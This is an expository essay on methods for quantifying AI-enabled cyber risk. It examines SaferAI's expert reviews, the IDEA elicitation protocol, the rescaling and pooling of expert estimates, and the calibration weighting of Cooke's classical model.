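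The most worrying explanation would be that the modellers deferred to the reviewer, because a single reviewer's bias would then go straight into the result. If a reviewer thought attackers were slightly better than the draft assumes and raised each of the ransomware model's nine uncertain technical steps by a tenth, the chance of success would rise by a factor of 2.4. Each change would look too small to refuse. The planted errors tested whether a reviewer accepts the modellers' mistakes, but not whether the modellers accept a reviewer's mistakes. The modellers could test this by having a reviewer slip in a few suggestions that he believes are wrong.

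*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives a more complete record, though from an unrelated field. It covers an experiment in which AI agents chose and carried out their own research projects, and an AI model reviewed the first drafts of the papers. Across four projects, the reviewing model raised 30 points, 20 of moderate severity and 10 minor. The agents adopted 21 in full and the other 9 in part. Earlier, an AI critic had raised 21 to 26 points in each project, and the agents had adopted most of them. This criticism changed how every project measured or compared things, but never which question the agent had chosen.

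Human modellers may behave differently from AI agents, but a reviewer of a risk model could similarly correct a dozen probabilities, see every correction adopted, and leave the list of steps and the choice of scenario unchanged. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to give the number of potential attackers its own parameter, because their estimate of willingness depends on that number. Adjusting the existing values would not have fixed this structural problem.

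### How people revise other people's numbers

Companies that forecast demand for their products have a similar routine, in which a planner adjusts a computer's statistical forecast. Because the company later learns how much it sold, researchers can compare both forecasts with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four.

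Most of the benefit came from large adjustments, while small ones often made forecasts worse. A plausible reason is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they only felt that a number was slightly off. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic about sales.

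This is mild evidence in favour of having experts review risk models, and a reason to distrust suggestions to move a probability by a few points without any new information. The comparison is limited because the planners started from a formula fitted to past sales, whereas a risk modeller's draft is itself a judgement. The planners also saw the results of their adjustments within weeks or months and could learn from them. A specialist who reviews a model of sabotage at a large power company may never find out whether a suggested change improved it.

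Psychologists have studied the modellers' side of the exchange too. In a typical experiment, people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate, and then give a final answer. The usual measure of the adviser's influence is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's. Someone who starts at 50%, hears 70% and settles on 56% has given the advice a weight of 30%, and the average weight across many later experiments has been roughly a third. Modellers who adopt a reviewer's number unchanged give it a weight of 100%.

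That contrast does not show that SaferAI's modellers were too deferential, because they chose reviewers for their expertise, whereas participants in these experiments often have no reason to think that the adviser knows more than they do. There is also a statistical argument for adopting the reviewer's number in full. Averaging two estimates is better than choosing one if they are about equally good and their errors are independent, but the draft has already influenced the reviewer's number. If that number is 30% of the way from the reviewer's own view to the draft, averaging it with the draft would give the draft a weight of 65% and the reviewer's own view only 35%. Averaging makes more sense when the reviewer has written down an estimate before seeing the draft.

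### Review with a paper trail

Earthquake engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Nuclear plants have to withstand earthquakes that may happen once in many thousands of years, so the estimates depend heavily on expert judgement, and teams in the United States had reached very different results for the same sites. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, published by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1997, sets out four levels of study, from a small team working mainly from the literature to a large project with expert panels and a series of workshops.

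Under these rules, the people who produce the estimates are responsible for them. The reviewers judge whether the team considered the full range of technically defensible views and followed a sound process, but they do not put their own numbers into the model. In the more elaborate studies, the reviewers follow the work from the beginning, because a reviewer who sees only the final draft may find a serious problem too late to fix it. They comment in writing, the team replies in writing, and the final report includes their closing assessment.

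SaferAI's reviewers both checked the modellers' values and supplied new ones when they disagreed. A specialist who replaces 85% with 60% becomes the source of the new number, so somebody else should review it. Murray and colleagues describe reviewing each scenario "at least once", so some models may have had a second review, but one person's replacement value could also have gone into a model unchecked.

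A full SSHAC study can take years, which makes sense for a nuclear plant but not for a cyber model that will need updating within months. Written comments and replies take much less time, and AI risk modellers could copy that part. Reports usually just thank their reviewers instead. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks two people for helpful comments during double-blind peer review and adds that reviewing does not imply endorsement. Halstead and Righetti credit an anonymous reviewer with substantially improving their report. Readers can tell from these acknowledgements that someone commented, but not which numbers changed or by how much.

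The nuclear industry's first large risk study made its assumptions explicit, so reviewers could criticise particular data sources and uncertainty estimates, according to the online essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The criticism was intense, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the findings in 1979, but the argument led to better methods. SaferAI likewise publishes its numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. Publishing the reviewers' changes as well would let experts examine disagreements that the modellers have already settled in private.

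### What a review log should record

A useful log would have a row for every parameter, including those that nobody changed. Each row would start with the draft's low, most likely and high values, followed by the reviewer's verdict: agreement, a proposed change, or no opinion. Reviewers need the last option because one person rarely knows everything in a model. A specialist in detecting intruders may have a strong view on execution and none on how many firms pay a ransom. Without a "no opinion" entry, readers couldn't tell whether a reviewer who left a value unchanged agreed with it or had no view.

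A reviewer who proposes a change should give a most likely value, a lower bound and an upper bound. A comment such as "a little high" leaves the modellers to guess the new value, as happened with privilege escalation, and a new most likely value without a range leaves the old uncertainty in place. The reviewer in SaferAI's test gave a range of 40% to 80% for execution, much narrower than the modellers' original 20% to 90%. If his range is right, the published model overstates the uncertainty of this step. The log should also include the reviewer's reason and whether it rests on data, on cases he has worked on, or on a general impression.

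The modellers would enter their decision, reason and final value next to the proposal, and could easily add the effect on the result. Because the model multiplies its parameters, the total changes by about the same proportion as the parameter, so moving execution from 85% to 60% lowers the expected damage by 29%. A second reviewer could sort the log by this column to see where to look first. The modellers should then recalculate the total with all the proposed changes, adopted or not, to see how far the first reviewer's model differs from theirs.

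Some entries apply to the review as a whole, including the estimates the reviewer wrote down before reading the draft, any warning about planted errors, comments on missing steps or routes, and the reviewer's field and connection to the project. Five of the people SaferAI's methodology paper thanks as advisers and reviewers also co-authored its cyber report. Such overlap is hard to avoid when so few people know both AI and cybersecurity, but readers should be able to see it.

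For nine models with about sixteen parameters each, a log with one row per parameter would have roughly 150 rows. Readers could use it to work out the adoption rate, how many values the reviewers considered, whether their changes mostly went up or down, and how much of the final estimate is theirs. For ransomware, new figures on victims and payments will keep arriving, so researchers could eventually check whether the drafts or the reviewers had been closer, as Fildes and colleagues did with sales forecasts. For sabotage of a power company, they may never be able to check, and the log would be the only evidence of what the review contributed.

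## Experts giving their own estimates in a structured panel

Reviewers of the baseline commented on numbers that the modellers had drafted, but for uplift in the ransomware model, SaferAI had nine specialists produce the numbers themselves under the IDEA protocol. This version of the Delphi method has two rounds of private estimates with an open discussion in between. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Other researchers have since used it to predict whether social science findings will replicate, as in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

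### The four stages

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run each stage. Before the estimates begin, the organisers describe the project on a group call and give each expert a code name. Until the discussion, the experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not one another.

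In the first stage, every expert answers every question alone. An analyst checks for slips, such as a number in the wrong box, and sends the panel a graph of all the answers under code names, with the group's average. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the answers that lie far apart, asking what could make the true value so high or so low. The discussion should reveal whether the experts have read the question in the same way, and it lets them share evidence that only some of them knew. They don't have to settle on one figure, because that could let a confident or senior member pull the others along. Afterwards each expert answers again in private, keeping or changing the first answers, and the analyst combines the second set with a formula.

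SaferAI departed from the guide in one respect by giving its experts the whole risk model from the start. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, to limit anchoring. There is a good argument for SaferAI's choice, because uplift is a difference from a baseline. If each expert used their own baseline, nobody could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about present-day crime.

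### Four questions for one number

For each parameter and each level of AI capability, the expert answers four questions:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range holds the true value?

The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from answering 0% and 100%, a range that always contains the true value but is uninformative. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, starts at 50% because a lower number would imply that the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely mean.

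Asking for the two ends of the range first should make experts think of reasons why the value might be very low or very high before they settle on a best guess. Someone who starts with a best guess of 20% may anchor on it and add a few points on either side. The fourth question is included because people are bad at producing a range that matches a set level of confidence. In experiments, ranges that people were asked to be 90% certain of have typically contained the true value only about half the time, which psychologists call overconfidence. It may be easier for people to judge how sure they are of a range they have already given.

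Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as an attack on a particular facility next year. Experts would otherwise have to say how probable it is that a probability is right, which many people find confusing. SaferAI asks all four questions for every parameter. This works for a step in an attack if the expert thinks of the answer as the share of many attempts that succeed, but that is harder to do for an attack nobody has tried.

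The format also leaves open what a "best guess" is. It could be the average of what the expert expects, the middle value, or the single most likely value (the mode). Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, and for quantities such as the number of criminal groups they fit a curve whose average is

average = (minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) ÷ 6

If the curve runs from 1 to 100 groups and peaks at 10, its average is 23.5. If the expert meant 10 as an average, the expected harm is calculated with more than twice the number they intended. The difference is small when a range is roughly symmetrical, but experts' ranges for unfamiliar quantities usually extend much further above the peak than below it.

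### How much the format reduces overconfidence

The four-question format comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In its three studies, a total of 79 specialists estimated either rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. After the researchers adjusted the specialists' ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is overconfident by about 12 percentage points, but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the format worked moderately better than a three-question procedure (by 0.61 standard deviations), but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04, which is almost no benefit, to 1.18.

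In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether the order of the questions matters. In three experiments with 550 adults recruited online, participants estimated percentages, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last.

Whether people gave their best guess before or after their range made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them, or how often they contained the true value. When adjusted to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points on errors of around 20 points. Only one of nine tests of this difference was significant, but the difference was in the same direction in all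 three experiments and was clear when the researchers pooled them.

Mandel and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor way to improve best guesses, since it needs three extra answers for a small gain. That matters less for a risk model, which needs the range anyway, so organisers may as well ask for the ends of the range first, though they should not expect this order to cure overconfidence. Any improvement probably comes from letting people state their own confidence, which some earlier research also supports. Experts may do better than online volunteers, many of whom failed basic attention checks, although the specialists' 68.1% was hardly higher. Readers of a risk model should therefore expect its 90% ranges to miss the true value more than one time in ten.

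### Putting ranges on a common scale

Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce ranges that nobody can compare directly. One expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%. The analyst therefore converts them all to the same level. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the common level, then

lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

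upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is that a step in an attack has a 20% chance of success, and the expert is 60% confident that the true figure lies between 10% and 40%. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from 10 to 15 points below the best guess, and the upper end from 20 to 30 points above it. The new range is 5% to 50%, which looks sensibly more cautious.

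Now suppose the step rarely succeeds. The expert's best guess is 1%, the range is 0.2% to 5%, and the confidence is 50%. Each side of the range stretches by a factor of 1.8, so the upper end becomes 1 + 4 × 1.8 = 8.2%, and the lower end becomes 1 − 0.8 × 1.8 = −0.44%, which is impossible for a probability.

When a range extends below zero, Hemming and colleagues cut it off at zero. But this expert said that 0.2% was the lowest plausible value, and the new range includes zero, which would mean the step never works. The cutoff also changes what the 90% means. The true value can't be below zero, so if the range contains it 90% of the time, it must be above 8.2% the other 10% of the time.

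The formula goes wrong because it adds and subtracts percentage points, while people tend to think about small probabilities in multiples. This expert has in effect said "about 1%, give or take a factor of five". To widen the range in multiples, we raise that factor to the power of S/C. Since 5 to the power of 1.8 is about 18, the range becomes 0.06% to 18%. The lower end stays positive, but the upper end is more than twice as high as before, and so is the harm at that end in a model that multiplies its parameters. We can't tell from the expert's four answers which version is closer to what they believe, because the answers don't specify how the remaining doubt is spread outside the range they gave.

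Larger probabilities can also produce negative values. When a range given at 50% confidence is rescaled to a common level of 90%, the lower end falls below zero if the lowest value is less than 44% of the best guess. For example, a best guess of 20% with a lowest value of 5% gives a lower end of −7%. For rare events, experts normally give ranges that span several multiples and report low confidence, and the ranges given with the lowest confidence are stretched most.

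Hemming and colleagues use the conversion mainly to draw graphs for the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any converted range that misrepresents them. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion. That is probably true for most quantities in ecology, but not for the 1% example. SaferAI's final model avoids negative values by fitting each expert's answers to a curve that cannot go below zero. The assumed shape of the curve then determines how much weight extreme values get. For a rare event, modellers could replace part of that assumption with the expert's judgement by asking a fifth question, about a value the expert would be very surprised to see exceeded.

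### Whether discussion improves the answers

Researchers can test whether discussion improves estimates only on questions whose answers they eventually learn. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to predict 14 measurements, including water temperatures, turtle strandings and the catch of coral trout. They divided participants at random into eight groups, which discussed their first answers by email for ten days. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 45 changed at least one estimate. Second estimates were more accurate overall, for both individuals and groups, although some revisions reduced accuracy.

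One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count on average per two-minute tow at a particular reef. In one group's first round, all but one expert answered 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer was high enough to raise the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Scientists treat 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so even the revised average would have wrongly indicated one.

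Much of this gain came from removing a single extreme answer. In the reef study's comments, one participant explains that their answer of 60 was a mistake and should have been 0.6. Two of the 14 questions also turned out to be ambiguous, although the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording. Discussion can catch such errors in a security panel too, because experts can spot a misread unit or an unclear question without knowing the true answer. Sharing evidence probably helps less when little evidence exists.

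The study had no groups that revised their answers without talking, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering an answer two weeks later. Hemming and colleagues' guide cites research by Hanea, one of its co-authors, and others in which adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the protocol also performed well in early studies against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The evidence supports including a discussion, but it comes mostly from questions that resolved within months and for which participants could look up earlier figures.

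### A trial with one parameter

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single probability, the chance that a criminal group attacking one of America's largest companies would succeed in creating and deploying malware with AI help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) reports on the two-hour online workshop in which experts estimated it. The experts received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

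The experts considered five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty and assumed for each that it was the hardest the AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They gave a single probability each time, without a range.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven completed every question. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers and partial answers from two people who left early. The organisers had put the experts in two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. The averages below come from the second estimates.

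| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

From the third puzzle on, group A had three members and group B had two. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that using AI well is itself a skill. The groups therefore disagreed about what a benchmark score means, and testing more AI systems on the same benchmark would not settle that disagreement. Murray and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely.

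The discussions brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the first puzzle, one member of group B went from 75% to 30%, and group A's answers narrowed from 27–35% to 28–29%. By the last puzzle, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The two remaining members both ended at 38%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached 38% separately, because they had been talking for most of two hours.

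Still, discussion may not have created the gap between the groups. After one five-minute discussion, first answers to the second puzzle already ranged from 35% to 55% in group A and from 25% to 30% in group B. With so few people, chance could easily have put the optimists about AI in one group. The organisers could have learned more by bringing the groups together at the end for a third estimate, to see whether either side's argument persuaded the other.

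Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answer with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or just once. SaferAI later settled the last question in its definition of the hardest solvable task.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates

The later ransomware panel gave experts much more time. They worked alone over weeks, met for one online workshop, and then worked alone again. Superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning, since a specialist in computer intrusions may have little practice with probabilities. The experts also received short calibration exercises and advice on forecasting.

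Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had 50 estimates to make per round, which meant giving 200 numbers and 50 written reasons. Redoing every estimate in the second round would have brought each expert's total to 400 numbers. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so 50 questions would take about three full days per round.

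The researchers could not check the answers against the truth, so they checked whether each expert expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

Murray and colleagues suggest that some experts adjusted their ranges appropriately while others may have been consistently over- or underconfident. The low scores are hard to interpret, though, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be far from the average and confident about it. The calculation also uses the width of each range without the confidence level the expert attached to it, so a narrow range at 50% confidence counts as more certain than a wide one at 95%, even if both express the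 same uncertainty. If the researchers pooled answers in different units, dollar amounts would have both wider ranges and larger distances than probabilities, which would raise the correlation for everyone. A high score also doesn't show that an expert was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because probabilities have an upper limit. The model's baseline chance of success is 6.4%, so even an AI that made every step certain to succeed would multiply successful attacks by less than 16. The number of groups or attempts has no such limit. Modellers who want a narrower estimate of total harm should probably spend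 more of the experts' time on these few quantities and less on the probabilities of the steps that make up most of the diagram.

Two other answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which taken literally means that AI would make criminals much worse at part of the attack. Murray and colleagues think that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was wrong and had no place in the format to say so. Another expert gave the same estimate for one parameter at all five levels of AI capability. That expert may have been careless, or may have concluded that this kind of AI skill makes no difference to that part of the attack. Requiring a comment whenever an answer falls below the baseline or stays the same across levels would distinguish these cases with very little effort.

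The panel tested the method on one of the most common kinds of cybercrime. Every step in that model has a baseline success probability of at least 50%, so the results don't show whether experts can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, which a model of a rare event may require.

A panel on sabotage of a power company would find the questions this panel disagreed on even harder. The experts would have to estimate how many state-backed teams would try, with hardly any past attempts to learn from, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Murray and colleagues also concede in their method paper that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, which probably understates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. They suggest modelling such events separately.

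### Time, money and the supply of experts

A single risk model requires up to a month of part-time work from each expert, so nine experts working through all nine of SaferAI's scenarios could need about 80 months of part-time work in total. The estimates also become outdated once AI systems can solve every task in the benchmark they rely on, because its scores no longer distinguish capable systems from more capable ones. The modellers then need a new benchmark and a new panel. The March workshop required only two hours from each expert and $200 for each one who could accept payment, but participants had little time to think.

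Many invited experts decline or drop out. SaferAI recruited 21% of the experts it approached for the ransomware panel. The reef study's organisers invited 305 people, of whom 101 agreed to take part, 76 completed the first round and 58 (19% of those invited) completed the second. Nobody knows how the others would have answered. Experts who spend weeks estimating AI risk may worry about it more than those who decline, which could bias the panel's estimates upwards without anyone noticing.

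Few people know both AI and cybersecurity, so the same names recur in SaferAI's studies. Of the nine March workshop participants who agreed to be named, one is also an author of the workshop paper and three are co-authors of the December cyber report. When the same few people advise on the method, supply estimates and help write the results, agreement between two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had done each one.

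Hemming and colleagues report that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well, so organisers should mainly ask whether a person can understand the questions, which could widen the pool. They recommend 10 to 20 participants from varied backgrounds, but cite research showing only minor gains beyond 6 to 12, so SaferAI's nine was a reasonable number. For sabotage of a power company, organisers could combine engineers who run electricity grids with people who test AI systems, and have each group explain what the other doesn't know during the discussion. Panels on biological weapons may need this mix even more, because Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity.

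## Combining experts and weighting them by track record

SaferAI's panel gave nine answers to each question, which the modellers had to combine into one input per parameter. Nearly any averaging method works when the answers are similar, but when experts disagree about a small probability, the choice of method can change the estimated harm severalfold. Modellers also have to decide whether to weight all experts equally or give more weight to those with better track records.

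### Three experts and one probability

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The modellers could combine these estimates by taking the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the three odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back to a probability.

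| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.34% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.48% |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the arithmetic mean is 3.6 times the geometric mean of odds, and expected harm would differ by the same factor. Gaps this wide occur only when probabilities are small, because two answers below 1% can differ by a factor of a thousand, while two answers above 10% can differ by at most a factor of ten.

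The arithmetic mean is easiest to justify when the experts have different pictures of the world. If three experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance is the average of their answers, 3.7%. The 10% answer accounts for 90% of that average, and lowering the smallest answer from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes it. This is reasonable if the high expert may know something the others don't, but it gives one careless high answer a lot of influence.

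The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts share the same evidence and each misjudges it by some multiple, because an estimate three times too high then cancels one three times too low. It is also externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling the answers and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each expert and then pooling. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. If new evidence doubles the odds of success, updating the arithmetic mean of 3.7% gives 7.1%, while updating each expert first and then averaging gives 6.8%. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero.

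The median is the safest choice when the modellers suspect mistakes, such as the misplaced decimal point in the reef study, because one absurd answer barely moves it. For the same reason, a lone expert who is right has little effect on it.

Experts also give ranges, and averaging the low ends and the high ends separately can exclude most of the values they consider likely. If one expert's 90% range is 1% to 3% and another's is 20% to 40%, the result is 10.5% to 21.5%, which leaves out the first expert's whole range and nearly all of the second's. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 expert studies in which the organisers later knew the answers to some of the questions. Ranges averaged this way failed a test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaging the experts' full probability distributions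 failed the same test in only one.

### How SaferAI turns answers into a total

Murray and colleagues also use simulation to average full distributions. They fit a curve to each expert's answer for each parameter. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, they use the PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a minimum, a peak and a maximum. They don't average best guesses because they interpret a best guess as the most likely value, and multiplying the most likely values of several parameters does not give the most likely total or the average one.

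A beta distribution cannot always match what the expert said, because it has only two adjustable numbers and the expert supplies three (the best guess and the two ends of the range). For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 1% with a 90% range of 0.2% to 5%, a beta curve that fits both ends peaks at about 0.6% and averages about 1.9%, so the simulation would use an average almost twice the expert's best guess. That may well be what the expert believes, since the range extends much further above 1% than below it, but the modellers should show experts the fitted curve and ask whether it reflects their view.

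The computer then picks one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability, and draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves. It multiplies these values to get a total and repeats the process thousands of times, picking an expert again each time.

Taking all the values from one expert matters because experts tend to be consistently high or low. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps an 80% chance of success, and another gives each step 20%. Averaging the two experts at each step gives 50% three times, or 12.5% overall. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 51.2% and 0.8%, which average 26%. The second result is right if the experts disagree about something that affects all three steps, such as how useful AI is to criminals.

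The pooled distribution is an equal-weight mixture, so its mean is the average of the nine experts' means. One expert with a high estimate can raise it far above the others' estimates. If eight experts expect around $200 million of damage a year and the ninth expects $5 billion, the mean is $733 million, though most of the simulated totals would still be close to $200 million.

The published results for the ransomware model are lopsided in this way. Murray and colleagues report that the mean of the human experts' total lies above the middle half of the simulated totals. This could be caused by one expert with very high answers or by several experts with long upper ranges. Recalculating the mean nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, would show which.

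The panel also saw a different kind of average from the one used in the model. The researchers summarised the first-round answers with medians for the group discussion to limit the influence of outliers, but the final simulation does not limit it. If the experts had answered 0.1%, 1% and 10%, they would have discussed a group figure of 1%, while the model would have used 3.7%. The researchers do show the experts the final aggregated results and invite comments, so an expert could notice the difference.

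### Extreme losses

The spread of simulated totals represents the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Suppose every expert agrees that a particular act of sabotage has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. Every simulated total would be $100 million, with no spread, even though the harm in any given year would be either zero or $10 billion.

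The abstract of the method paper mentions claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but the simulation supports a narrower claim, that there is an X% chance that *average* annual damage exceeds $Y. In the sabotage example, damage has a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion in a given year, even though average annual damage has no chance of exceeding that amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability for a given year. Calculating it would require an inner loop in the simulation that draws actual outcomes for each set of parameters. They left this out to keep the first version simple, but list it as a possible extension.

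The estimate of average damage may also be too low. The researchers expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes account for much of the total. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, and the catastrophe causes 91% of the damage. A specialist who has worked on 50 such attacks has a 60% chance of never having seen the catastrophic kind, and would probably put the average near $1 million. The PERT distribution doesn't correct this, because its fixed maximum is based on the expert's range.

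If the modellers treated extreme events separately, as Murray and colleagues recommend, they would ask experts how much damage an ordinary attack does, what share of attacks turn catastrophic, and how much damage a catastrophic attack does, instead of asking for average damage. Experts would still have little evidence for the last two estimates, but they would have to state them explicitly, and readers could see how much of the total depends on them.

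### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far do not account for how good each expert is at estimating. In 1988, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, now known as the classical model. Experts answer seed questions from their own field before or alongside the real questions. The organisers already know the answers to the seed questions or soon will. They score each expert on the seed questions and use the scores as weights when combining the answers to the real ones.

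For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers count where the true answers actually fell and calculate

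statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in a band, p is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%), and Σ means that they add up the four bands. The statistic is zero when every share matches and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by bad luck. Organisers find it from a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

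With ten seed questions, suppose 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the true answers fall into the four bands. The empty bands add nothing, and the other two each add 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45). The statistic is 2.11, which gives a score of 0.55. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the statistic is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

| True answers in each band | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
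| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

An expert with no answers outside the range scores lower than one with two, because a 90% range should miss about one time in ten, and an expert who never misses may be giving ranges that are too wide. The third row is more worrying because an expert whose 90% ranges miss four times out of ten is badly overconfident but still scores 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With 20 questions and the same proportions, the score would drop to 0.006, so organisers need a good number of seed questions to tell experts apart.

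Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward vague answers, since an expert can be well calibrated with uselessly wide ranges. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. For each question, the organisers take a scale that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% at each end. The score for that question is Σ p × ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives each band and r is the share of the scale the band covers. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, one who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88, and one who answers 18, 20 and 22 scores 2.6.

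Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the highest product of the two scores, scoring that answer as if it came from one more expert.

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight much more than information does. Suppose the expert with hits of 0, 5, 5 and 0 typically has an information score of 0.88, and the one with hits of 3, 2, 2 and 3 typically has 2.6. Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.49 and 0.005, so the first expert gets 99% of the weight even though the second gives much narrower ranges. If the three experts who answered 0.1%, 1% and 10% had weights this uneven, their pooled estimate could fall almost anywhere between 0.1% and 10%.

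### Whether the weights improve the estimates

There is a strong case for testing experts in some way. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in the same 33 studies, from 2006 to 2015. Calleo (2026) found in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that 75% of 453 experts in 45 studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

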